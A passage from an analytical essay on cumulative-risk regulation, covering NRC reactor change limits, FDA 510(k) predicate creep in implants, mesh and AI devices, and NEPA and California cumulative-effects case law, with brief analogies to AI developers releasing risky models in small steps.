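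- *Large early release frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before emergency measures such as evacuation take effect, so that people nearby could suffer early health effects.

The first is a proxy for the risk of dying from cancer years later, and the second for the risk of dying soon after the accident. Owners may estimate those health risks directly, but this requires modeling how a release spreads and whom it harms, which adds uncertainty.

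The limits on both frequencies come from safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. These define an acceptable risk from nuclear plants as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces, so this absolute limit was originally set by comparison with other risks. Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, made this point in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) and suggested that the limits might have to change if other industries had become safer.

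The NRC's "total" core damage frequency covers every cause of accident at one reactor. The limit is therefore on attributed risk, and the guide has no limit for all reactors together. The United States had 104 power reactors in 2010. If every one had been at 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance of at least one core damage accident in the country would have been about 1% a year.

### The acceptance regions

The table shows how the guide treats a change, with all figures per reactor-year.

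| Change in core damage frequency | Change in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Decrease | acceptable on this point, whatever the total |
| Increase below 10⁻⁶ | Increase below 10⁻⁷ | considers it without a full calculation of the total, unless the total appears considerably above the limit |
| Increase of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Increase of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage, or 10⁻⁵ for large early releases |
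| Increase above 10⁻⁵ | Increase above 10⁻⁶ | would not normally consider it |

A request has to meet the limits for both core damage and large early releases. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower throughout, so a change that weakens the containment building can fail even if it makes core damage no more likely.

The rule combines a marginal criterion with an absolute one, and the larger the increase in risk, the more the owner must show about the total. This saves work on estimating the total when the increase is small and that work would be least useful. Analysts can estimate a small change by examining only the part of the risk model it affects, whereas an estimate of the total depends on every assumption in the model.

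Under the first row, a plant over the limit can still make improvements. For example, a change from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ would pass, even though the result is still above 10⁻⁴.

The NRC describes the boundaries as "intentionally blurry", because risk assessments are approximate and can't yet include some influences, such as how well an organisation runs its plant. Staff examine a request more closely as it approaches a boundary. An owner whose request is slightly over a boundary can argue that the analysis was too pessimistic, or that the change has benefits not counted in the figures.

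The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry. It could in principle have let owners remove any safety measure beyond the legal minimum of "adequate protection" if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than it was worth.

### The five principles

Passing the numerical test is only one of five conditions. A change should:

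1. meet current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption;
2. be consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails;
3. keep sufficient safety margins;
4. increase risk only by a small amount consistent with the safety goals, if it increases risk at all;
5. come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

The acceptance regions concern only the fourth principle. Suppose an owner wants to replace an automatic backup pump with one that staff must start by hand. The calculated increase in core damage frequency might be only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC could still object under the second principle, because it prefers engineered systems to procedures that people carry out.

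Defence in depth also offers some protection against accidents that nobody has thought of, which no risk assessment can include. The monitoring plan helps if the analysis was wrong about something more ordinary, such as how quickly valves deteriorate when staff test them less often. When the uncertainty is large, the NRC expects owners to introduce a change in stages.

The owner must also describe the benefits of a change that increases risk, and the benefits should be in proportion to the increase. Such a change is therefore hard to justify if it has no benefits, even if it is within every numerical limit.

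### Three requests

Suppose that each of the following requests meets the other four principles and the limits on large early releases.

The first plant has a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its owner asks for an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The new total would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the NRC can consider the request.

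The owner of the second plant asks for the same increase, but that plant is already at 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit, so the NRC would normally refuse. The added risk is the same in both cases, and only the absolute limit distinguishes them. A rule that allowed each change to add 5% of the current risk would get these decisions backwards, refusing the first plant, where the increase is 17%, and accepting the second, where it is 2.5%.

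The second owner then asks for an increase of only 5 × 10⁻⁷. An increase this small doesn't usually require a calculation of the total, but the NRC already knows that this plant is over the limit. If the total is "considerably higher" than 10⁻⁴, under the guide, the focus shifts to finding ways to reduce the risk, and the owner may have to explain why the plant shouldn't adopt them. The guide doesn't define "considerably", and people could reasonably disagree about whether twice the limit qualifies. The NRC would probably give the request a difficult review rather than refuse it automatically.

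The owner of the first plant might instead make twenty requests, each for an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷. Each is below 10⁻⁶ and passes by itself, but together they add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC would not normally consider a single request for that much, even if it combined the twenty changes, because the NRC compares the cumulative effect of a combined request with the same limits. The owner therefore has a reason to submit the changes separately, as an AI developer does under a marginal criterion with a moving baseline.

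### Tracking cumulative change

The NRC deals with this by tracking cumulative change. Ideally, the risk assessment behind each new request already includes the effects of earlier changes. If it doesn't, the owner must list the effect of every change submitted to the NRC but not yet included in the assessment. By the twentieth request, staff would therefore see either a total that had risen by 1.71 × 10⁻⁵ or a list of nineteen increases adding up to that amount.

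When a requested increase is close to a boundary, as 9 × 10⁻⁷ is, the owner must also address the cumulative effect of past changes, the trend in the plant's risk, and whether a smaller increase could achieve the same purpose. An owner who made 180 requests for 10⁻⁷ each would add the same 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ in total, but each request would be further from the boundary.

But there is no numerical limit on how much a series of changes may add. Commissioner Apostolakis, one of the NRC's five members, pointed this out in the voting record, and the 2018 revision doesn't set one either. Staff can object to the trend, but the only firm limit is the one on the plant's total risk. The first plant could make 77 changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ without exceeding 10⁻⁴, more than tripling its risk.

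This is still much better than a marginal criterion alone, because the limit on total risk stays fixed even if the baseline drifts up toward it.

### The dispute over new reactors

That room can be very large for a new reactor. In 2010, the NRC's staff told the commissioners that most new designs had estimated core damage frequencies at or well below 10⁻⁶. For a reactor at 10⁻⁷, an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would multiply the risk by ten but still count as "very small" under the guide. An increase just below 10⁻⁵ could multiply the risk by about a hundred, and the total would still be about a tenth of the limit.

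In *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors*, Borchardt (2010) explained the NRC staff's concern that owners could erode most of a new reactor's extra safety through a series of permitted changes. The NRC had said since 1985 that it expected new designs to be safer than earlier ones, and when it certified one of them it had warned against significantly eroding the extra safety. Inspections raised a related concern, because the NRC decides how strongly to respond to poor performance partly by how much that performance raises the core damage frequency. A new reactor could therefore deteriorate a long way, relative to its original condition, before the NRC stepped in.

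The staff offered three options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the existing guidance | rewards owners of safer reactors with more flexibility | may allow a significant loss of the extra safety |
| 2. Revise the guidance, including what counts as a "small" change | helps to preserve the extra safety while leaving the details open | leaves little time before expected applications, and may conflict with the safety goals |
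| 3. Set lower numerical limits for new reactors | helps to preserve the extra safety | gives safer reactors less flexibility than older ones |

The staff recommended the second option, and the NRC's expert advisers on reactor safety agreed. Industry representatives wanted the same rules for old and new reactors. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought it was too early to choose but argued that the public should get the benefit of safer designs through stricter limits.

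This was partly a disagreement about baselines. A rule to preserve the extra safety would use a frozen baseline, the reactor's condition when the NRC licensed it. Decisions under the existing rule depend on how much risk a change adds and whether the total is tolerable. People living near the plant face the same added risk from an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷ whether the reactor started at 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁵. But they would be right to feel misled if they had accepted the plant because its risk was only 10⁻⁷.

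The commissioners mostly supported keeping the existing limits. Kristine Svinicki called regulating an inherently safer group of reactors "a problem worth having". Commissioner Ostendorff argued that companies had planned their reactors assuming the NRC would keep its stated policies. In 1990, the NRC had already rejected a proposal to make the core damage goal ten times stricter for new designs.

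William Magwood doubted that owners would have reason to make new plants less safe, since many of the safety features also made the plants cheaper to run. But he also noted that owners of existing plants routinely used their safety margins to increase power output, which weakens this argument. He saw nothing wrong with owners of new plants doing the same if the plants remained far safer than old ones.

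Apostolakis was the only commissioner to approve the staff's recommendation outright, but he warned that the low risk estimates might later rise. They left out site-specific external hazards such as earthquakes and tornadoes, and independent analysts might find further risks. If a reactor's true frequency turned out to be 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷, an increase of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would be only 9%. The possibility that the estimates are too low makes a tenfold rise less likely than it looks, but it is also a reason to keep the extra safety, which the plant may need.

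In March 2011, the Commission decided that its existing goals and Regulatory Guide 1.174 were "sufficient for new plants", and that new plants should have more operational flexibility than old ones. It also told the staff to test the rules on realistic scenarios. Borchardt (2012), in *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors*, reported that the licensing exercises had revealed no potentially significant loss of the new plants' extra safety. This was reassuring about the kinds of change owners were likely to request. But the staff had taken the Commission's decision as given, and the exercises couldn't show what decades of small changes would do to a real plant.

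The exercises on inspection found more problems. The existing limits were generally suitable, but one index of how reliably safety systems performed would be largely ineffective for new reactors. The staff wanted to add rules that didn't depend on calculated risk, such as a limit on how long equipment could remain out of service. According to a later NRC voting record, the Commission then asked the staff to give more thought to "relative risk metrics" for inspection findings. Ostendorff had similarly suggested earlier that the NRC track changes in a reactor's risk as a ratio to its original level. This would show a tenfold rise even where the rules allowed it, and the NRC could do it without making the acceptance limits stricter.

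### Changes that need no approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, plant owners can make some changes without NRC approval. They need approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident they have already analysed, or if it fails any of several other tests. Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover changes that don't need approval. "Minimal" is a marginal criterion with no numerical limit, and the NRC had too little experience with risk assessment to set one when it introduced the regulation.

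That may soon change. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed broad reforms to licensing and oversight. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a new way for owners to make changes without approval if they meet numerical limits. Each change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the large early release frequency. The plant's cumulative risk would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release, and the owner would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

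The proposal is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174 in one way, because even the smallest change would have to meet a limit on the total. The plant at 2 × 10⁻⁴ could not use this route. But a plant starting at 3 × 10⁻⁵ could make forty changes of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ without the NRC reviewing any of them beforehand, and together they would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the twenty requests in the earlier example.

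The committee supported the proposal overall but was concerned that owners would have little guidance on how to judge safety margins and defence in depth. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review a request, and the committee recommended that early audits concentrate on them. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when the NRC completed a rule on the use of government test data. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described that rule as the NRC's first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The committee's July letter still cited the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174.

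According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the NRC has already adopted an alternative to the 50.59 criteria for advanced reactors whose licences rely more heavily on a probabilistic risk assessment than those of older plants do.

### What the scheme relies on

The NRC's method requires a credible estimate of the plant's total risk. Even after decades of work, that estimate can change while the plant stays the same. Apostolakis recalled that analysts recognised the importance of external hazards only in the early 1980s, and of accidents during shutdown several years later. If a plant's estimated risk is 6 × 10⁻⁵ and a better study of earthquakes adds 5 × 10⁻⁵, the total exceeds the limit. The NRC would then normally refuse increases above 10⁻⁶ that it could have considered before the study.

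Each plant also has a single licensee, so no other company can use up the margin between the plant's current risk and 10⁻⁴. The owner of a plant at 2 × 10⁻⁴ can't excuse the excess by pointing to a more dangerous plant. Closing one reactor doesn't make accidents at another more likely, so a reactor's attributed risk and added risk are almost the same.

Someone has to assess all the changes together. The NRC reviews the larger ones, but the owner alone decides on changes that meet the 50.59 test, and the July proposal would let owners approve more changes on their own. The limit on total risk can constrain these changes only if the owner keeps the risk assessment up to date and the NRC checks it.

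## Medical device clearance: comparison with earlier products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets nearly all medical devices onto the market without an estimate of total risk like the one a reactor owner has to maintain. A manufacturer usually has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device.

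This route is called 510(k), after a section of a federal law that Congress amended in 1976 to bring devices under regulation. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices and some class I devices go through 510(k).

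The 510(k) test is a marginal criterion that in principle permits no increase in risk, like GAMAB in European transport. Unlike GAMAB, it lets a manufacturer choose a mediocre device as the predicate, the earlier product used for comparison. The FDA also compares the new device with the predicate rather than comparing total harm with and without the new device, so a hip implant as safe as its predicate passes even if surgeons will put it into twice as many patients.

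### How the FDA decides

FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance document, sets out the legal test. In order, the questions are:

1. Is there a valid predicate? It can be a device that was on the market before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved from class III to a lower class, or one that has already passed the 510(k) test.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
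3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, with no significant change in materials, design or energy source? If so, the new device passes.
4. If there are such changes, do they raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
5. If they don't, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

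Suppose a company changes a bone screw from steel to titanium. The new screw raises the same questions as the old one, such as whether it will break or corrode. The company can therefore answer them by testing both screws in a laboratory, and may not need to test the new one in patients.

A device's danger to patients hardly affects whether it can serve as a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA initiated its removal from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. If a manufacturer voluntarily withdraws a device because it harms patients, other companies can still use it as a predicate.

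In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the clearance process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and concluded that it gives the public little protection. The Court therefore allowed a patient to sue a manufacturer for negligent design even though the FDA had cleared the device. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later said that the average review took under 20 hours and that the FDA looks only at equivalence, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective" the original device was.

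### Predicate creep

Small differences between each device and the one before it can add up over a chain of clearances, until the last device is very unlike the first. This is called predicate creep. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) traced a cancer test back through two predicates in *Left to Their Own Devices*.

| Cleared | Device | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Remedi HS Drug Profiling System | tests for illicit drugs |
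| 2005 | BioPlex 2200 software | helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders from blood samples |
| 2008 | Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test | identifies where in the body a tumour began |

All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but the fact that a drug test works well is no evidence that a cancer test does.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, studied the same problem in a robotic surgical device, using the FDA's product codes, which sort devices by type. They partly blame the lack of clear official definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use", which has led manufacturers to interpret the terms broadly and reviewers to apply them inconsistently. As a result, the FDA has sometimes cleared a new kind of device as equivalent to an old one.

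Creep can also happen without any change of purpose, because small losses of safety, like small steps in uplift, are hard to detect. If 5% of patients with the old implant need a second operation and 5.25% of patients with the new one do, a trial would need about 120,000 people in each arm to detect the difference reliably. After seven such steps, each raising the failure rate by 5% of its previous value, the rate would be 41% higher than at the start. Many devices have surely improved from one generation to the next, but the 510(k) test doesn't require improvement.

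Drug trials have a similar problem, biocreep, but the FDA limits it by checking that each drug would beat a placebo. The 510(k) process has no equivalent of the placebo.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR, a hip implant with a metal ball and socket, back through 95 earlier devices. A manufacturer can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so an implant can combine components that no surgeon has used together. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer used because patients did badly with them.

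The ASR needed replacing unusually often. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes the researchers' argument that a clinical trial might have revealed this. The high replacement rate was visible after nine months in Australia's national joint registry, which allowed comparison with all other conventional hip replacements, and the rate later rose much higher. But a registry covers far more patients than a normal trial, so a trial might have missed the early difference and found the problem only if it had run for several years.

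From 1976 to 1995, the FDA cleared 701 hip devices through 510(k) and approved only 34 through the stricter premarket approval process, which requires clinical data, according to *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices*.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons use mesh to reinforce weak tissue, for example in repairing a hernia. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as the public records allowed. It found 771 claims of equivalence, involving 400 earlier devices. A typical new mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

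Of the 74 new meshes with a known predicate, Zargar and Carr traced 52 (70%) to products from before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to show that a device was safe or effective. They traced each of the rest to a device whose predicate was not on record. In the study's summary, they report that 97% of the devices descended from six old meshes. This figure is less certain than the 70% because they appear to have added up the descendants of each of the six, so a mesh with several predicates may have been counted more than once.

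The FDA's website had no clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. The site mentioned laboratory tests for three of them but named only one test, which measured how much pressure the mesh could take before it burst.

Three of the 400 predicates (less than 1%) were later recalled for flaws in design or materials that caused serious harm, but 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them. Those 12 may not share the flaws, since a later designer may have changed the faulty part. But the FDA publishes only a device's immediate predicates, so a surgeon or manufacturer would have to reconstruct the chain to find out whether a device descended from a recalled one. Zargar and Carr suggest that the FDA publish the full family trees, which would be cheap and wouldn't require changing the test.

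The worst results came when manufacturers moved mesh to a new part of the body. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* explains that the first mesh for pelvic surgery, the ProteGen sling, had as its predicate Mersilene, a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. Sixty-one products for transvaginal surgery reached the market through claims of equivalence that led back to ProteGen and Mersilene. None had clinical trial evidence at the time, and the first randomised trials were published a median of five years after clearance.

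By then, many patients had the implants. The FDA issued a first warning in October 2008 and a second in July 2011, according to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*. In the second, the FDA found that complications were considerably more common than expected, and that mesh did not improve symptoms or quality of life more than conventional surgery did. In 2016, the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into class III, so manufacturers could no longer rely on comparison with an earlier device.

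### Predicates with a recall

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite direction from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious, for defects that could well injure or kill someone. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall.

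The researchers calculated the 44.1% from devices that had already been recalled, so it isn't the share of devices with a recalled predicate that are later recalled themselves. They therefore also compared new devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with a matched group whose predicates did not. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later, with a 95% interval from 3.59 to 11.40. If 1% of the matched devices had one, 6.4% of the first group would, so most devices with a recalled predicate would still avoid a serious recall.

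Inherited flaws are one likely reason for the difference. Another is that some companies have poor quality control and base new products on their own older ones. In that case, choosing a better predicate would help less than the ratio implies.

### AI-enabled devices

The same process covers medical AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that reached the market by 2023. The FDA had cleared 668 of them (96.7%) through 510(k), and only six of the 691 had a reported randomised trial.

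*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the predicates (the earlier products used for comparison) of 155 AI devices that passed the 510(k) test in 2024. The devices relied on 141 main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. Comparing a learned model with conventional software can still be useful, because the FDA can ask for tests of the new product on scans with a known diagnosis. But the older product's record provides little information about how a learned model will fail, for example on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

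The chains are also growing quickly. When more than one of the 2024 devices used the same predicate, the median time since the predicate's clearance was 1.4 years, compared with an average of about 4.5 years for mesh. At those rates, seven generations would take about ten years for AI devices and over thirty for mesh.

*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI that assesses plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance does not establish that two current products agree or certify any benefit to patients. Two programs could each be equivalent to a different earlier product and still give the same patient different results.

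In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Depending on the details, the approach could mean judging a device by how well it performs instead of by its similarity to earlier products.

### The case for replacing 510(k), and the replies

In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, an independent health adviser to the US government, concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while it relied on equivalence to earlier devices. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement instead of modifying the process further. It did not conclude that the devices already on the market were generally unsafe. Zargar and Carr also want to end the process, at least for implants like mesh.

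Defenders can point out that serious recalls are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) covered 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), of which 6.2% had a recall of any kind and 0.3% had a Class I recall. The overall recall rate was higher for surgical mesh and similar tissue products, at 10.8%. These figures are reassuring about the typical device, but they undercount the harm because, as Zargar and Carr note, doctors often stop using a flawed mesh without any recall.

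Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is weak evidence about which process is better, because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous products. A heart valve will have more serious recalls than a catheter under any process. Critics of 510(k) also can't conclude much from the fact that 97% of recalled devices had come through it, since most devices do.

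Another reply is that the process involves more evidence than its critics suggest. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes how a manufacturer may have to submit laboratory, software and even clinical tests. Many class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements that the FDA sets for all devices of a type, regardless of the predicate. In these cases the FDA already combines the comparison with a fixed standard. How much protection this gives depends on the standard. For example, in its 1999 guidance on mesh, the FDA asked for tests of the mesh's strength, but not of how it held up under repeated strain.

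The most persuasive reply is that if a company had to run a full trial whenever it improved a battery or a screw, patients would wait years for small improvements, and some companies wouldn't bother to make them. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, accepted that long trials are expensive and can delay effective devices, but warned against assuming that new devices are better. The argument about delay is strong for a new battery but much weaker for a permanent implant in a part of the body where nobody has tried it.

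The FDA has also cleared some high-risk devices through 510(k), and the argument about small improvements doesn't justify doing so. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (2012), the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III (high-risk) devices this way from 2003 to 2007. The US Government Accountability Office concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require full approval.

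### Choosing better predicates

In 2018, the FDA considered steering manufacturers away from old predicates, for example by publishing the names of devices that relied on a predicate more than ten years old. It dropped the idea after public comment. New software may well be more secure than old software, but an implant that has been in patients for decades has a track record that a new one lacks. A 2023 analysis described by MedTech Dive supports the FDA's decision. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, while devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

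The FDA's 2023 draft guidance therefore focuses on the predicate's quality instead of its age. It recommends that manufacturers choose a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- still performs safely, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem connected with its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

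For instance, if reports show that an infusion pump's batteries often fail and injure people, the maker of a new pump should choose a different predicate. If there isn't one, the maker should explain how the new pump avoids the problem.

*FDA proposes significant shift to 510(k) process in draft guidance* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Covington, predicted that the guidance would drastically change how manufacturers choose predicates. But the recommendations are not binding, and the legal test would stay the same. The recommendations also can't help with flaws that nobody has noticed yet. The three recalled meshes had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls, about as long as the average mesh predicate had been when a new device cited it, so many manufacturers following the advice would have found no problems on record.

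The guidance was still a draft in March 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it and companion drafts on implants and clinical data as "under construction", below the documents that the agency intended to publish that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's main priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

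### Fixed performance criteria

Since 2019, the FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* has allowed some manufacturers to show that a device meets the agency's published performance criteria instead of testing it against the predicate. The manufacturer still has to name a predicate, because its device must have the same indications for use and must not raise different questions of safety.

A fixed criterion limits how far creep can go. Suppose the FDA required a suture to hold at least 10 newtons, and the first suture held 15. If each new suture were 5% weaker than the last, the next seven would pass, and the eighth would fail at 9.95. If the FDA only compared each suture with the previous one, all of them could pass as long as the tests were too imprecise to detect a 5% loss. But even the fixed criterion would allow almost all of the first suture's extra strength to be lost, much as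 the owner of a very safe new reactor can use up most of its extra safety.

The pathway is optional and covers only ten types of device, including sutures, bone screws, urinary catheters and soft contact lenses. Their safety depends largely on properties that a laboratory can measure in advance. Extending the pathway to hip implants or pelvic mesh would be much harder, because the FDA would first have to know which measurements predict how an implant will perform after years in the body.

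## Environmental assessment: small additions to a large existing burden

A power plant adds smoke to air that cars, farms and other plants already pollute, so regulators have to judge a small addition to a burden with many causes. American environmental law has dealt with this problem for over fifty years. Some of its rules make agencies consider the existing burden, and one limits both the addition and the total.

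### When a federal project needs an impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The agency must describe the effects and compare the project with alternatives, including not going ahead. If it isn't clear whether the effects are significant, the agency usually writes a shorter assessment. If it then finds no significant impact, it doesn't have to write the full statement.

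A project judged alone may therefore not need a full environmental impact statement. Suppose a river's fish start to die once logging roads add more than 100 tons of sediment a year, and an agency is considering twenty roads that would each add eight tons a year. No single road comes near the limit, but together they would add 160 tons.

NEPA's threshold determines how much study a project gets, not whether it can go ahead. An agency may choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017).

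### The federal rule on cumulative effects, 1978 to 2026

In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that addressed the problem of the twenty roads by requiring agencies to consider cumulative effects, meaning a project's own effects added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. If twelve roads existed and seven more were likely, an agency assessing a new road would have to discuss the combined 160 tons of sediment instead of only the new road's eight.

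In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality repealed its definition of cumulative effects and told agencies to focus on effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the project. It restored cumulative effects in 2022. But in 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that the Council had never had the authority to issue binding NEPA regulations, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump directed the Council to propose rescinding the regulations. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect that April, and a final rule with the same title (2026) made the removal permanent on 8 January 2026.

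In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what NEPA requires. A federal board had approved the Uinta Basin Railway, which would carry crude oil out of Utah, but a lower court faulted the board's review for neglecting the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, and that the lower court should have deferred to the board much more. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that the Court also reaffirmed a 2004 precedent that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent.

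The Court reasoned that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", a phrase from tort law. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* accepts that reviewing the "proposed action" is a sensible starting point, given NEPA's wording. But an agency can't always understand the proposed action's effect without knowing about other projects. Eight more tons of sediment do far more damage in a river that already carries 95 tons than in a clean one. After *Seven County*, an agency can still consider those projects' effects, but it is less likely than before to lose in court if it doesn't.

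At the end of 2026, agencies must still write a statement for projects with significant effects, but no government-wide regulation requires them to study cumulative effects. The law firm Pillsbury describes a decentralized system in which each agency follows its own procedures. NEPA itself may still require some cumulative analysis. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court read the statute to require agencies to consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a cumulative effect on a region. This requirement might cover the twenty roads if the agency proposed them all at once, but probably not if it proposed one a year.

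### California's answer to "our share is tiny"

California has its own environmental review law, which the federal changes don't affect. It requires an impact report for any project that may have a significant effect, including one whose effects are "individually limited but cumulatively considerable".

In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), the California Court of Appeal considered a proposed coal-fired plant in the San Joaquin Valley. The plant would supply energy to a tyre factory that had nearly closed, which would have eliminated about 600 jobs. The valley already had too much ozone, which damages crops. The city's consultants nevertheless concluded that the plant's contribution to ozone would be insignificant, because it would emit only a small share of the county's ozone-forming gases.

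The court rejected this "ratio" theory, under which "the greater the overall problem, the less significance a project has". A plant that emits one ton a day would account for a tenth of the emissions in a county that emits ten tons, but only a thousandth in a county that emits 1,000, so it would seem least harmful where the air is most polluted.

The ratio also doesn't show the combined effect of many plants. According to the state's Attorney General, companies were planning about 116 more energy projects in the valley, but the impact report listed only 30, all in the middle of the valley. If each of the 116 added 0.9% of current emissions, total emissions would roughly double.

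The consultants also assessed emissions from the plant separately from those of the trucks and trains that would bring its coal, and found each insignificant. The court objected to "chopping up a proposed project into bite-size pieces". Releasing a risky AI model in several small steps is the same tactic. The plant's emissions alone would raise the level of fine particles by only 1 to 2%, but that would take it over the federal limit.

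The California Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to traffic noise in *Los Angeles Unified School Dist. v. City of Los Angeles* (1997). The noise level outside a high school was 72.1 decibels, already above the recommended maximum of 70. A development plan would add 2.8 to 3.3 decibels. The city called this insignificant because people hardly notice an increase of less than five decibels.

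Decibels are logarithmic, so an increase of three decibels roughly doubles the sound energy. Four successive plans that each added three decibels would all pass the city's five-decibel test, but together they would multiply the sound energy by about 16. The court pointed out that the noise already exceeded the limit even though the city had adopted several earlier plans for the area, at least one of them after environmental review became law.

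The court found that the city had asked the wrong question and should have considered whether any further noise mattered at a school that was already too loud. It did not decide that the extra noise was significant. The city had also ignored the setting, even though an increase that hardly bothers someone at a bus stop may disturb a student in a classroom.

### Not every additional molecule

In 1998, California's Resources Agency tried to exempt very small contributions to a cumulative problem. Under its new guidelines, a contribution was "de minimis", or too small to matter, if conditions would "essentially be the same whether or not the proposed project is implemented". This is a marginal criterion whose baseline moves as other projects add to the existing burden.

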